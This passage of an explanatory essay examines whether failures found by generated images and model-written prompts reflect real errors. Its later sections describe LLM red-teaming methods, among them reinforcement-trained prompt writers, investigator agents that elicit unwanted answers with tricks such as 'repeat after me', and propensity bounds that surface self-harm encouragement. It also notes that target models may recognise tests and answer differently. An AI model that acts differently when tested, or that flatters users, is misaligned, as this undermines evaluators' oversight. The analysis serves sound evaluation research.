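With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, this is 2.326 / 22.36, or 0.104. Even if a model classifies 99 percent of the sphere correctly, a typical point is within about a tenth of the sphere's radius from an error, however the errors are arranged. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 radii apart.

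The proof sketch in the paper includes an extra factor of √2, which would raise the result to 0.147. But the curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot omits this factor and closely matches the average distances they measured from a million sampled points to an actual cap. The geometry also supports 0.104, because a point outside the cap can move almost straight towards it.

This distance reveals little about how often errors occur. Doubling the limit on distance from 0.104 to 0.208 would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The theorem limits how far away errors can be at a given error rate, but nearby errors don't imply a high rate, because many tiny, scattered errors can lie close to every point. At the measured distance of 0.18, the formula allows any error rate up to about 3 in 100,000, but the 10 million error-free points from the inner sphere suggest that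 the true rate was below about 3 in 10 million.

A simpler network in the same paper shows how a model can have errors that random inputs almost never trigger. This network rotates the input, squares each coordinate, multiplies it by a learned weight and compares the total with 1. It classifies both spheres perfectly only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the weights were outside that range, and each of these causes an error for points along its axis. A random point is spread over all 500 axes, so weights that are too high offset others that are too low. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that the network would misclassify fewer than one random point in ten billion. A search could find a correctly labelled failure on the true manifold, but a user would be unlikely to encounter one.

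It is uncertain how far this applies to real images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a related theorem for spheres that holds whatever the shape of the class boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof about real images.

Gilmer and colleagues' own calculation for MNIST digits supports that caution. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't require errors to be this close, and a better model could have the same error rate with errors farther away.

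The effect also depends on the number of dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the search on FONTS varied only a few transformation settings, and the learned generators had 10 latent dimensions. These small search spaces may help explain why the success rates tracked test error so closely. Searches in larger latent spaces have many more directions in which to find a rare error.

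### Is the classifier likelier to err than the generator?

Song and colleagues used a GAN to generate images of chosen digits that fooled classifiers. They also gave a theoretical reason to think the classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the generator's intended label. They argued that the generator should be more stable than the classifier because it turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while the classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. A small move in latent space would then be more likely to change the classifier's prediction than what the image shows.

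Their argument begins with a random matrix that has m inputs and n outputs. Its entries are independent, and none is larger than K in size. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is no more than

4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm.

This limit falls with more outputs and fewer inputs, both of which favour the generator. Song and colleagues then assumed that trained networks behave similarly near any given input. They acknowledged that they had not rigorously proved this.

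But the formula doesn't support the comparison between the two networks. Each output is a sum of m terms, and no term can change by more than εK, so no output can change by more than εKm. This limit is the second part of the formula, and it holds for every matrix with entries no larger than K, random or not. The first part is the only one that contains n, and it only loosens the limit. The generator's large number of outputs therefore gives it no advantage here.

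A network with fewer inputs has a lower limit if K is the same for both networks, but there is no reason to expect K to be the same. A generator has to produce every variety of digit from a short list of numbers, so it may need to respond strongly to each number.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because changing one latent number in a trained generator changes many neighbouring pixels together, for example by bending a whole stroke. Even if the assumption held, the average change per pixel would be a poor measure of stability. Closing the lower loop of a 5 turns it into a 6, yet most of the 784 pixels stay the same.

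The search keeps only images on which the classifier disagrees with the intended label, so its results aren't typical points, even if the generator is more stable than the classifier at a typical point. The share of these images that are generator errors depends on how rare the classifier's real errors are, which a comparison of average stability doesn't measure. Maryam and colleagues' raters left most of the misclassified images unconfirmed, so it would often be unsafe to assume by default that the classifier is wrong.

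### Does training on the failures reduce real errors?

If generated failures resemble a classifier's ordinary errors, training on them should reduce its errors on real data. To test this, Stutz and colleagues searched throughout training for the latent changes that most increased the classifier's loss, and trained it on the resulting images with their original labels.

Training on these failures substantially reduced test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained when a learned generator replaced the true FONTS program. The gain was still significant on EMNIST digits, but it largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and shrank on CelebA, where the generators were less accurate. With one generator for all classes, training on the failures slightly increased test error because some of the images no longer matched their labels.

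Random latent changes didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain came from looking for failures and not just from adding variety. Stutz and colleagues also ran the search without the generator, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating real training images in whatever way most increased the loss. This restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing and did better than applying the same transformations at random, so the generator had probably limited the gain.

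Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar test on larger photographs. They used StyleGAN, a GAN with separate controls for style, such as viewpoint and colour, and for fine random detail. They adjusted one set of controls or the other to produce images that fooled a classifier trained on ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. In a check that also covered cars and cats, the majority vote of three people matched the intended label on 99.2 percent of the images, so wrong labels probably had little effect on the training.

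They then trained the classifier on 400,000 real photographs and 100,000 generated failures.

| Test images | Accuracy without the failures | Accuracy with the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| New failures made by changing fine detail | 0% | 81.2% |
| New failures made by changing style | 0% | 76.9% |

Poursaeed and colleagues present this as a success, because training on norm-bounded noise usually makes a classifier worse on ordinary photographs. But the classifier learned to handle most of the generated failures without improving on real photographs. It still misclassified about one real photograph in eight, so the generated failures can't have had much in common with those errors. The generated failures may show situations that are rare in real photographs, or depend on details peculiar to StyleGAN. The changes to fine detail were barely visible, so some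 of the failures they caused may also have been hidden noise attacks. Alternatively, the 400,000 training photographs may have left little room for improvement, since Stutz and colleagues saw the largest gains with small training sets.

The experiment had no comparison group trained on ordinary StyleGAN images. If a model improves after training on generated failures, some of the improvement may simply come from having more images, because synthetic images can improve a classifier even when nobody has selected them for difficulty. In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), adding ordinary synthetic images improved accuracy on small colour photographs when the generator closely matched the real data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of synthetic and real images made it more accurate on real photographs taken under changed conditions.

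Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, included this control, though they trained their classifiers entirely on synthetic images. Their method starts with ordinary images from a diffusion model. Whenever the classifier's accuracy on real photographs stops improving, the method generates new images and guides them towards high values of

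H = −Σ f(y | x) · log f(y | x),

where f(y | x) is the classifier's confidence in label y and the sum covers all labels. H is highest when the classifier is equally unsure about every class. The guidance therefore looks for difficult images, which are not always misclassified.

Difficult images were much more useful for training than ordinary ones from the same generator. On ImageNet, training on 640,000 images from the guided method gave higher accuracy on real photographs than training on 13 million ordinary synthetic images for the same number of steps. The table compares longer training runs on synthetic and real data, with accuracy in percent. The row for ordinary synthetic images comes from an earlier study with a different training schedule.

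| Training images | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real photographs | 82.6 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| 64 million ordinary synthetic images | 54.0 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
| 9.1 million synthetic images, with guidance | 55.1 | 57.2 | 13.4 |

The last column is the most relevant here, because ImageNet-A consists of natural adversarial examples that were found rather than generated. The guided images raised accuracy on it by 4 percentage points over ordinary synthetic images, while real photographs raised it by 20. Training on difficult generated images therefore helps a classifier with difficult real ones, but much less than training on ordinary photographs does.

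The generator accounts for part of the gap. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), a classifier trained on real photographs reached 77.26 percent accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Training on images generated from class labels alone gave at most 68.5 percent. Images generated from DINOv2 or DINOv3 representations, which are numerical summaries of image content, gave better results than the real training set once they outnumbered it three to one.

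Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that strong guidance made the classifier worse, which they attribute to harmful outliers among the images it was least sure about. When they instead generated a large pool of ordinary images and kept the 130,000 most uncertain ones, moderate selection again helped and too much did harm. Selection doesn't alter any pixels to fool the classifier, so hidden noise patterns can't explain why the selected images were useful.

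The same experiments show that some failures are temporary. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tracked images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set. Earlier in training, before learning from any of these images, the classifier had made fewer errors on them. They conclude that which images are difficult changes as the classifier learns. Selection probably contributes too, since a set of images chosen because a model gets them wrong at one moment will include some that it gets wrong only then. A search on a single finished model can find the same kind of accidental error.

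Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, identified the 30 to 40 percent of real training images that a classifier was slow to learn. They added some noise to each and had a diffusion model remove it to produce a similar new image. Adding these variants to the training set reduced test error more than adding the same number of variants of randomly chosen images, and more than adding variants of every image. On a set of flower photographs, test error was 8.55 percent without synthetic images, 8.92 percent when they applied an existing image-editing method to the whole training set, and 8.08 percent when they applied it only to the images that were slow to learn.

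The results also depended on how closely the new images followed the real ones. When Nguyen and colleagues had the diffusion model start from pure noise instead of a difficult photograph, the classifier did worse than with no synthetic images. Generated variants can therefore help when they stay close to difficult real examples. But the researchers didn't search for new failures, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on failures found with a generator would also help. Testing that would require training one classifier on real photographs plus generated failures with confirmed labels, and another on the same photographs plus an equal number of ordinary generated images, then comparing their errors on new photographs.

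## Do generated failures carry over to other models and real photographs?

Many generated images that fool one classifier also fool others not used to generate them, but the rate varies widely. Most of Song and colleagues' digits fooled only the network under attack. NatADiff's images fooled eight other classifiers 64 percent of the time at its best setting, and Adversarial Scenario Attack's fooled ten others about half the time. A high rate may reflect a weakness that the models share, but it can also come from a generator artefact or a wrong label. Ruling those out takes human labels and real photographs.

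### What transfer can show

Suppose a generator is asked for a dog in fog, and none of five classifiers labels the image a dog. The classifiers may all depend on a clear view of the coat, which fog also hides in real photographs. They may instead all be reacting to an odd texture that the generator adds to every foggy scene. Or the image may look more like a wolf, in which case the classifiers are right and the label is wrong.

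Human labels catch the wolf. Separating the fog from the texture takes four accuracy figures for each classifier:

| | No fog | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | a | b |
| Real photographs | c | d |

Without fog, the gap between a classifier's accuracy on photographs and on generated images measures how much harder the generated images are. If fog lowers accuracy by about the same amount on both, the fog is probably responsible. If the drop is much larger on generated images, the generator is probably changing something else whenever it adds fog. The classifiers share a weakness only if fog greatly lowers each one's accuracy on photographs.

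### Real photographs that fool many classifiers

Real photographs that fool one classifier can also transfer to others. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. They collected candidates for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each one. They discarded a photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they selected by hand clear pictures that each showed a single class.

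The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 test cut these to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut them to 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 photographs. The researchers estimate that their graduate students, who had memorised the classes, could label about 90 percent of them correctly.

Classifiers with different designs also misclassified most of the photographs. DenseNet-121 got about 2 percent right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent right on standard photographs from the same classes. ResNet-152 got 6.1 percent, and DeiT-base, a transformer, got 28.2 percent. These scores date from 2021 or earlier. By 2022, CoCa, a Google model trained on billions of images, had reached 90.2 percent, about the level estimated for people.

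After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers relied too heavily on colour, texture and background. The classifiers associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These associations suggest a cause but don't show how many errors it explains. In a small experiment that tested the cause more directly, a classifier confidently labelled one picture a banana, but recognised the object correctly after the researchers changed the colours.

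They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A, and it still classified less than 2 percent of the remaining images correctly. By contrast, Poursaeed and colleagues' scene classifier learned to recognise most new StyleGAN failures after training on others. The comparison is rough because the training sets differed greatly in size, but it suggests that failures from a single generator have something in common that a classifier can learn quickly, and that real failures are more varied.

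### How selection distorts comparisons

ImageNet-A's very low early scores are also partly due to how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs. Suppose two equally good classifiers are each wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, with 60 errors in common. On a test set built from the first classifier's errors, the first scores 0 percent and the second scores 40 percent. On a test set built from the second classifier's errors, the ranking is reversed.

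ImageNet-A shows this effect. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plots many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The curve bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to select ImageNet-A's photographs, and the paper attributes most of the bend to that selection. A model slightly better than ResNet-50 can therefore appear to be a large improvement on ImageNet-A.

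In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the distortion on language tasks. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy questions from a test. A language model, called the adversary, first turns each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, drops the questions that most of them get right, and repeats on the rest. The researchers ran it with 18 different adversaries on four test sets.

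On MNLI, a textual entailment test with three possible labels, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 for guessing. The scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the order of the models shifted from one adversary to the next. Filtering with a model's own pretrained version hurt it most. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

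The filter also tended to keep questions with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and they agreed less about the questions that survived when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Searches with image generators have the same problem, but people had written every sentence here, so selecting for failure is enough to collect doubtful labels even without a generator.

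People can introduce the same bias when they write questions to fool a particular model. In two of the three rounds of ANLI, an entailment test, writers tried to fool RoBERTa-large. Most other models scored at about the level of guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model's score to judge how difficult a test is. For generated images, that means reporting the surrogate model's errors separately from those of other models.

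### Generated images that several models get wrong

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, applied this kind of selection to generated images. They had Stable Diffusion draw objects from 113 classes against 468 backgrounds, with 47 textures and in 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". They kept only the images that all four of their surrogate models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) got wrong. People then checked these images, and 4,835 remained. No gradient steered the generator, so the failures can't be due to a hidden noise pattern tuned to one model.

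Before selection, the largest CLIP surrogate recognised 94 to 96 percent of the generated images, compared with 75 percent of ImageNet photographs. Stable Diffusion's usual artefacts were therefore not a serious obstacle, at least for CLIP. But the selected images came from the 4 to 6 percent that CLIP got wrong, and badly drawn objects could easily make up a large share of those.

The human check is therefore important. Graduate students screened the images first. Crowd workers then judged, for each image in a sample, whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as one. The study excluded workers who failed hidden test questions, and reports 91 percent agreement among the 679 who passed.

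This is a lenient check, because both questions reveal the intended answer. If a picture shows something halfway between a ladle and a measuring cup, a worker can truthfully agree that it would serve as a ladle, but a classifier that labels it "measuring cup" isn't clearly wrong. Asking workers to name the object, or to choose between the two classes, would have caught such cases.

Even so, unclear labels can't explain most of the failures of standard classifiers. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.7 percent on ImageNet photographs to 12.6 percent on ImageNet-D. Among 25 models, those that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on ImageNet-D, which wouldn't happen if most of the labels were wrong.

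Zhang and colleagues then compared generated failures with real ones. They took the ImageNet photographs that all the surrogates misclassified and tested three other models on them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

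The paper concludes that generated failures transfer to other models about as well as real ones, although the real ones transferred better. A high transfer rate therefore doesn't require generator artefacts. But the result doesn't show that the two sets fool models for the same reasons. Any set of images that four models get wrong will be hard for a fifth, whatever the reason, and photographs chosen this way will include some with wrong ImageNet labels.

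The scores for the vision-language models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 need careful interpretation. Each model had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely, so guessing would score 50 percent. LLaVA did no better than that on ImageNet-D as a whole, and it scored only 36 percent on objects made of unusual materials. LLaVA also takes its image features from a CLIP model of the same design as one of the surrogates, so its results provide little independent evidence that the failures carry over to other models.

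A training experiment suggests that some of the failures happened because classifiers were unfamiliar with generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier, ResNet-18, with about 111,000 extra images, which were either ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that the surrogates had recognised.

| Extra training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-D | Accuracy on ObjectNet (real photographs) |
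|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 10.4% | 24.8% |
| Easy generated images | 27.9% | 26.1% |

Training a classifier on easy generated images more than tripled its accuracy on ImageNet-D. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings, training on these images gave only 1.3 points higher accuracy than training on extra photographs. The classifier probably learned a good deal about how objects look in Stable Diffusion's images, since it should have gained more on ObjectNet if it had mainly learned to cope with strange backgrounds and materials.

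### When the plate is empty

*CNS-Bench* tested a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on images that Stable Diffusion generated without any attack. Each prompt was "A picture of a" followed by the class name, for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 labelled only 68 percent of the images correctly. This 32 percent error rate is close to the three in ten estimated earlier from NatADiff's results, which supports the view that many of NatADiff's apparent successes needed no attack.

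One problem is that a class name can mean something different to the generator than it does in ImageNet. Textual inversion reduces this mismatch by adjusting the vector for an invented word, without changing the generator, until prompts containing that word reproduce a given set of photographs. In *CNS-Bench*, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 68 to 74 percent when the images were generated using a word learned from ImageNet's photographs of each class.

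Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) had introduced this use of the technique in *Dataset Interfaces*. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 recognised the plate in only 2 percent of the images, which made grass look like a severe weakness. They then repeated the test, replacing "plate" with a word learned from ImageNet's images of plates.

| Images of plates | ResNet-50's accuracy |
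|---|---|
| Learned word, no change | 90% |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75% |
| Learned word, empty plate | 6% |
| Ordinary word "plate", in the grass | 2% |

Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but the plates Stable Diffusion generated were almost always empty, and the missing food caused most of the failure. To confirm this, the researchers photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The classifier's answers on those photographs pointed to the same cause.

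The classifier's weakness was therefore real, but the prompt misdescribed it. A developer who then collected photographs of full plates on lawns would not have fixed the main problem. Testing the same pictures on other classifiers wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because any classifier trained on ImageNet's full plates might well fail on them too.

Searching for real photographs doesn't always solve the problem either. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates were empty. A tester who compared those photographs with ImageNet's would have blamed the cutlery for any effect of the missing food. Taking four kinds of picture of a plate was a better check than downloading hundreds of photographs, because the images being compared should differ in the condition under test and in as little else as possible.

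The plates are a single case with few photographs. The study also generated images for 23 conditions, including snow, dusk and unusual colours, and measured how far each one lowered the accuracy of many classifiers. It compared changed images with unchanged ones from the same generator, which removes the effect of artefacts common to both. Classifiers that did better on the unchanged images also tended to do better when the background changed, but this tendency was much weaker when the lighting changed. Vendrow and colleagues do not report the matching drops on real photographs for these conditions, so they give no correlation between the two that would show how far to trust the other generated results.

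Automatic filters can also distort the measured drop in accuracy. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard images that seemed to lack the object or the intended condition. The filter kept 92.6 percent of unchanged images but only 29.9 percent of those meant to show a person beside the object. *CNS-Bench* tested a CLIP filter on human-labelled images. When the filter was set to catch 90 percent of the images that no longer showed their class, it also removed 36 percent of the valid ones. Many of those were hard to classify, so removing them made classifiers look more robust than they were. A filter that also compared each changed image with its original removed only 12 percent of the valid ones.

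### From one generated image to many photographs

Photographing plates tests one suspected weakness at a time. Augustin and colleagues automated the search for real photographs by using generated images as queries. Each query retrieved the 20 most similar photographs from a collection of billions. For every photograph that fooled the vision-language model, they retrieved 50 similar photographs, removed near-duplicates and tested the model on the rest.

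The last step matters because a group of different photographs that all cause the same mistake is much stronger evidence of a real weakness than a single error, which could be an accident.

For the object "dam", text prompts from a language model led to four groups of photographs, all of natural waterfalls or stretches of water. Generated images led to ten groups, which also included autumn leaves, sunsets and cartoon frogs. The photographs are real, so generator artefacts can't explain why other vision-language models made some of the same mistakes.

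### Do the failures last?

Results on ImageNet-A suggest that even widely shared failures can disappear within a few years. Progress on ImageNet-D was less steady. LLaVA scored 49.7 percent and its successor LLaVA-1.5 scored 72.0, but one version of the newer LLaVA-NeXT scored only 64.8.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It is a test of 544 questions meant to be easy for people. Some ask how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, or what colour certain letters in a neon sign are. People wrote the questions, and no search adjusted the pictures to fool a model. The test is relevant here because the researchers selected questions that models got wrong. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, then wrote close variants that some model also got wrong.

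They collected the questions between May and July 2026 and published results for 18 models in November. Sixteen of those models came out after collection ended. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try.

Progress doesn't explain all of that improvement. An initial question qualified if five models, with four attempts each, gave even one wrong answer in total, so some questions were included because of a chance error. Even the models that made those errors would probably get many of the questions right if asked again. Retesting the original five models would show how much of the improvement is real.

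Kelly and colleagues also measured whether models were right every time. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four similar questions and asked each question six times. If a model gives c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six scores only 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. By this measure the best five models averaged 86 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

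Two checks screened for faulty questions. The first required at least three of four people to solve the initial question in each family, which eliminated 64 of 315 families. The second, an audit, removed 115 of the remaining 251 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. Nearly half of the families that passed the human test were therefore faulty, another sign that selecting for failure collects bad questions. After the audit, human disagreement no longer predicted the models' mistakes. Models did slightly worse on questions that all four people had solved than on those that three had solved.

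Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, mostly miscounted objects and misjudged positions or directions. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks.

Most of the picture questions use images generated by Google's Gemini, so artefacts could still contribute to models' errors. Kelly and colleagues point out that people found the vision questions the easiest, and that Google's own models had no advantage on them. This shows that the pictures are readable, but it doesn't rule out artefacts misleading a model. Comparing scores on the generated pictures with scores on the photographs in the same test would be a better check.

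A failure that transfers to nearly every model may not extend to another picture of the same kind. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions tested the same skill and had passed the same audit, but only 11 of 324 attempts at them were wrong. Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on just one question.

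## Do prompts written by language models reveal failures users would meet?

A chat model replies in free text, so testers can't grade its answer by comparing a predicted label with the correct one. In the usual automated test, one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge, often a third model, decides whether the answer is acceptable. The prompt writer is the generator, as in the attacks on text classifiers, and it can write prompts that no user would type, much as an image generator can draw a digit that nobody can read. Two other sources of error matter more here than for classifiers. The judge can mark a good answer as a failure, and the target model can recognise a test and answer differently than it would for a user.

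### Sampling, selection and reinforcement

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher to generate the questions, giving it the text "List of questions to ask someone: 1." and sampling half a million different continuations. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies, marked 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7 percent) as offensive. Because the questions are unguided samples, the study has the baseline that several of the image experiments lacked.

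The researchers then tried to make failures more common. One method put five earlier questions into Gopher's prompt as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. This method raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. Training Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive replies gave a similar failure rate, but the new questions were less varied.

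Reinforcement learning increased the rate of offensive replies the most. It rewarded Gopher for each question according to the judge's score, with a penalty that kept the trained model close to its starting point. With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of the replies were offensive, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A user might well ask that, so the weakness could be genuine, though the 40 percent figure mostly reflects the same weakness found repeatedly.

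With a slightly stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as those written by paid human testers. But 36 percent of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the questions written after reinforcement learning and 2.3 percent of the unguided questions. The model-written tests therefore had a larger share of innocent questions, and an offensive reply to an innocent question is more worrying for ordinary users than an offensive reply to an offensive one.

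### Working backwards from a bad answer

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model, the investigator, to write prompts that would make a target model give a particular unwanted answer. They first collected the target model's answers to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. This taught it to write prompts on the right topic, but not ones that reliably produced the answer. In the next stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each unwanted answer, and training favoured those that made the answer more probable.

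Let x be a prompt, y the unwanted answer, p_θ the investigator and p_m the target model. The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ · H(p_θ) − β₂ · H(p_θ, p_m).

The expectation is high when the prompts make y probable. H(p_θ) is high when the investigator writes many different prompts. H(p_θ, p_m) is high when the target model assigns the prompts a low probability as pieces of text, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt in proportion to

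p_m(x) · p_m(y | x).

A tester wants prompts that people often write and that often lead to the bad answer. But p_m(x), the target model's estimate of how probable a text is, may differ greatly from how often users send that text.

Some investigators learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the unwanted answer, but a chat model that repeats a false sentence on request hasn't made a factual error. Li and colleagues responded by training a series of investigators, lowering each one's reward for prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write. After one investigator had settled on repetition, the next learned to lead into the answer with a summary or a list of topics.

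The same failure can usually be worded in many ways, so Li and colleagues also let a judge decide whether an answer matched a description. For a factual error, the description pairs a question with a false answer, such as "due to deoxygenated blood" for why veins look blue. A model proposes a response containing the error, and the investigator looks for a prompt that leads to that response. The method achieved an 85 percent hallucination rate. Every search began with the error it was meant to produce, so this figure measures how well the search works. A prompt may succeed by hinting at the false answer, so a useful comparison would be how often plain questions about veins produce the same error.

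### A lower bound on a rare failure

Rare failures are hard to search for because they provide little feedback. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, someone who samples 100 answers will probably see no failure, and won't notice if a new wording doubles the rate. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tackled this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that introduces the lab's work, describes how Transluce trained models to write realistic prompts, guided by a "propensity bound". This is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers match a written description. Chowdhury (2025), who helped develop it, called it a variational lower bound.

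Bounds of this type rely on a helper model that gives bad answers on purpose. The tester then calculates how likely the target model was to give the same answers. For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives answer y, q(y) the probability that the helper does, and J(y) the judge's score from 0 to 1. If the helper can produce every bad answer, the target model's average score is

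P = Σ p(y) · J(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y) · J(y) / q(y)].

The last expression is an average over the helper's answers. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log P ≥ Σ q(y) · log[p(y) · J(y) / q(y)].

If the helper misses some bad answers, the bound is lower but still holds.

Suppose a user shows a chat model a poor business plan, and the model has two flattering answers that the judge would score 1. It gives answer A 0.9 percent of the time and answer B 0.1 percent of the time, so the true rate of flattery is 1 percent. The bound depends on the helper:

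| Helper's answers | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 1.0% |
| A and B equally often | 0.6% |
| Always B | 0.1% |

For the middle row, the ratios are 0.009/0.5 = 0.018 and 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Averaging their logarithms with equal weight and then exponentiating gives the square root of their product, so the bound is 0.006. The bound equals the true rate only when the helper gives the bad answers in the same proportions as the target model. Apart from sampling error, a poor helper can make the bound too low but not too high. So a high bound is evidence that the failure is common for that prompt, but a low one might only mean the helper was badly chosen.

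The calculation also needs the target model's probability for each answer, which is easiest to get when the model's weights are public. Transluce searched open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found failures that nobody had reported before, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. The bound applies to the prompts that the search produced. It doesn't measure how many users would write something similar, and it includes any errors the judge makes about the answers.

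### When the judge is wrong

When real failures are rare, a judge's errors can make up a large share of the reported failures, just as badly drawn images can when a classifier is accurate. A search can raise that share by favouring prompts whose answers the judge misclassifies. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example. Asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, a Llama 2 chat model replied politely that cats aren't sentient and can't be friends with humans. The reply is wrong but harmless, yet the automatic judge gave it a 98.7 percent probability of being toxic.

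In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty when they searched six open-weight models for strange or harmful replies to single prompts. An early version of their judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. To fix such errors, people labelled replies from the search, and a language model rewrote the judge's list of yes-or-no questions to match their labels. The team repeated this until the judge and the people agreed consistently. But the judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models tested, and it may miss its own mistakes.

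The catalogue contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour. For each one, the researchers sampled many more replies to measure how often it occurred. Some appeared in 1 percent of replies and others consistently. Some hardly need a judge to identify them, such as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

Reducing a judge's scores to pass or fail can exaggerate differences between models. Anthropic used Bloom, a tool that generates test scenarios, to compare 16 models on "delusional sycophancy" and three other behaviours. Anthropic counted a failure whenever the judge scored the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. Under that rule, a model that always scored 6 would have a failure rate of zero, and one that always scored 7 would have a rate of 100 percent.

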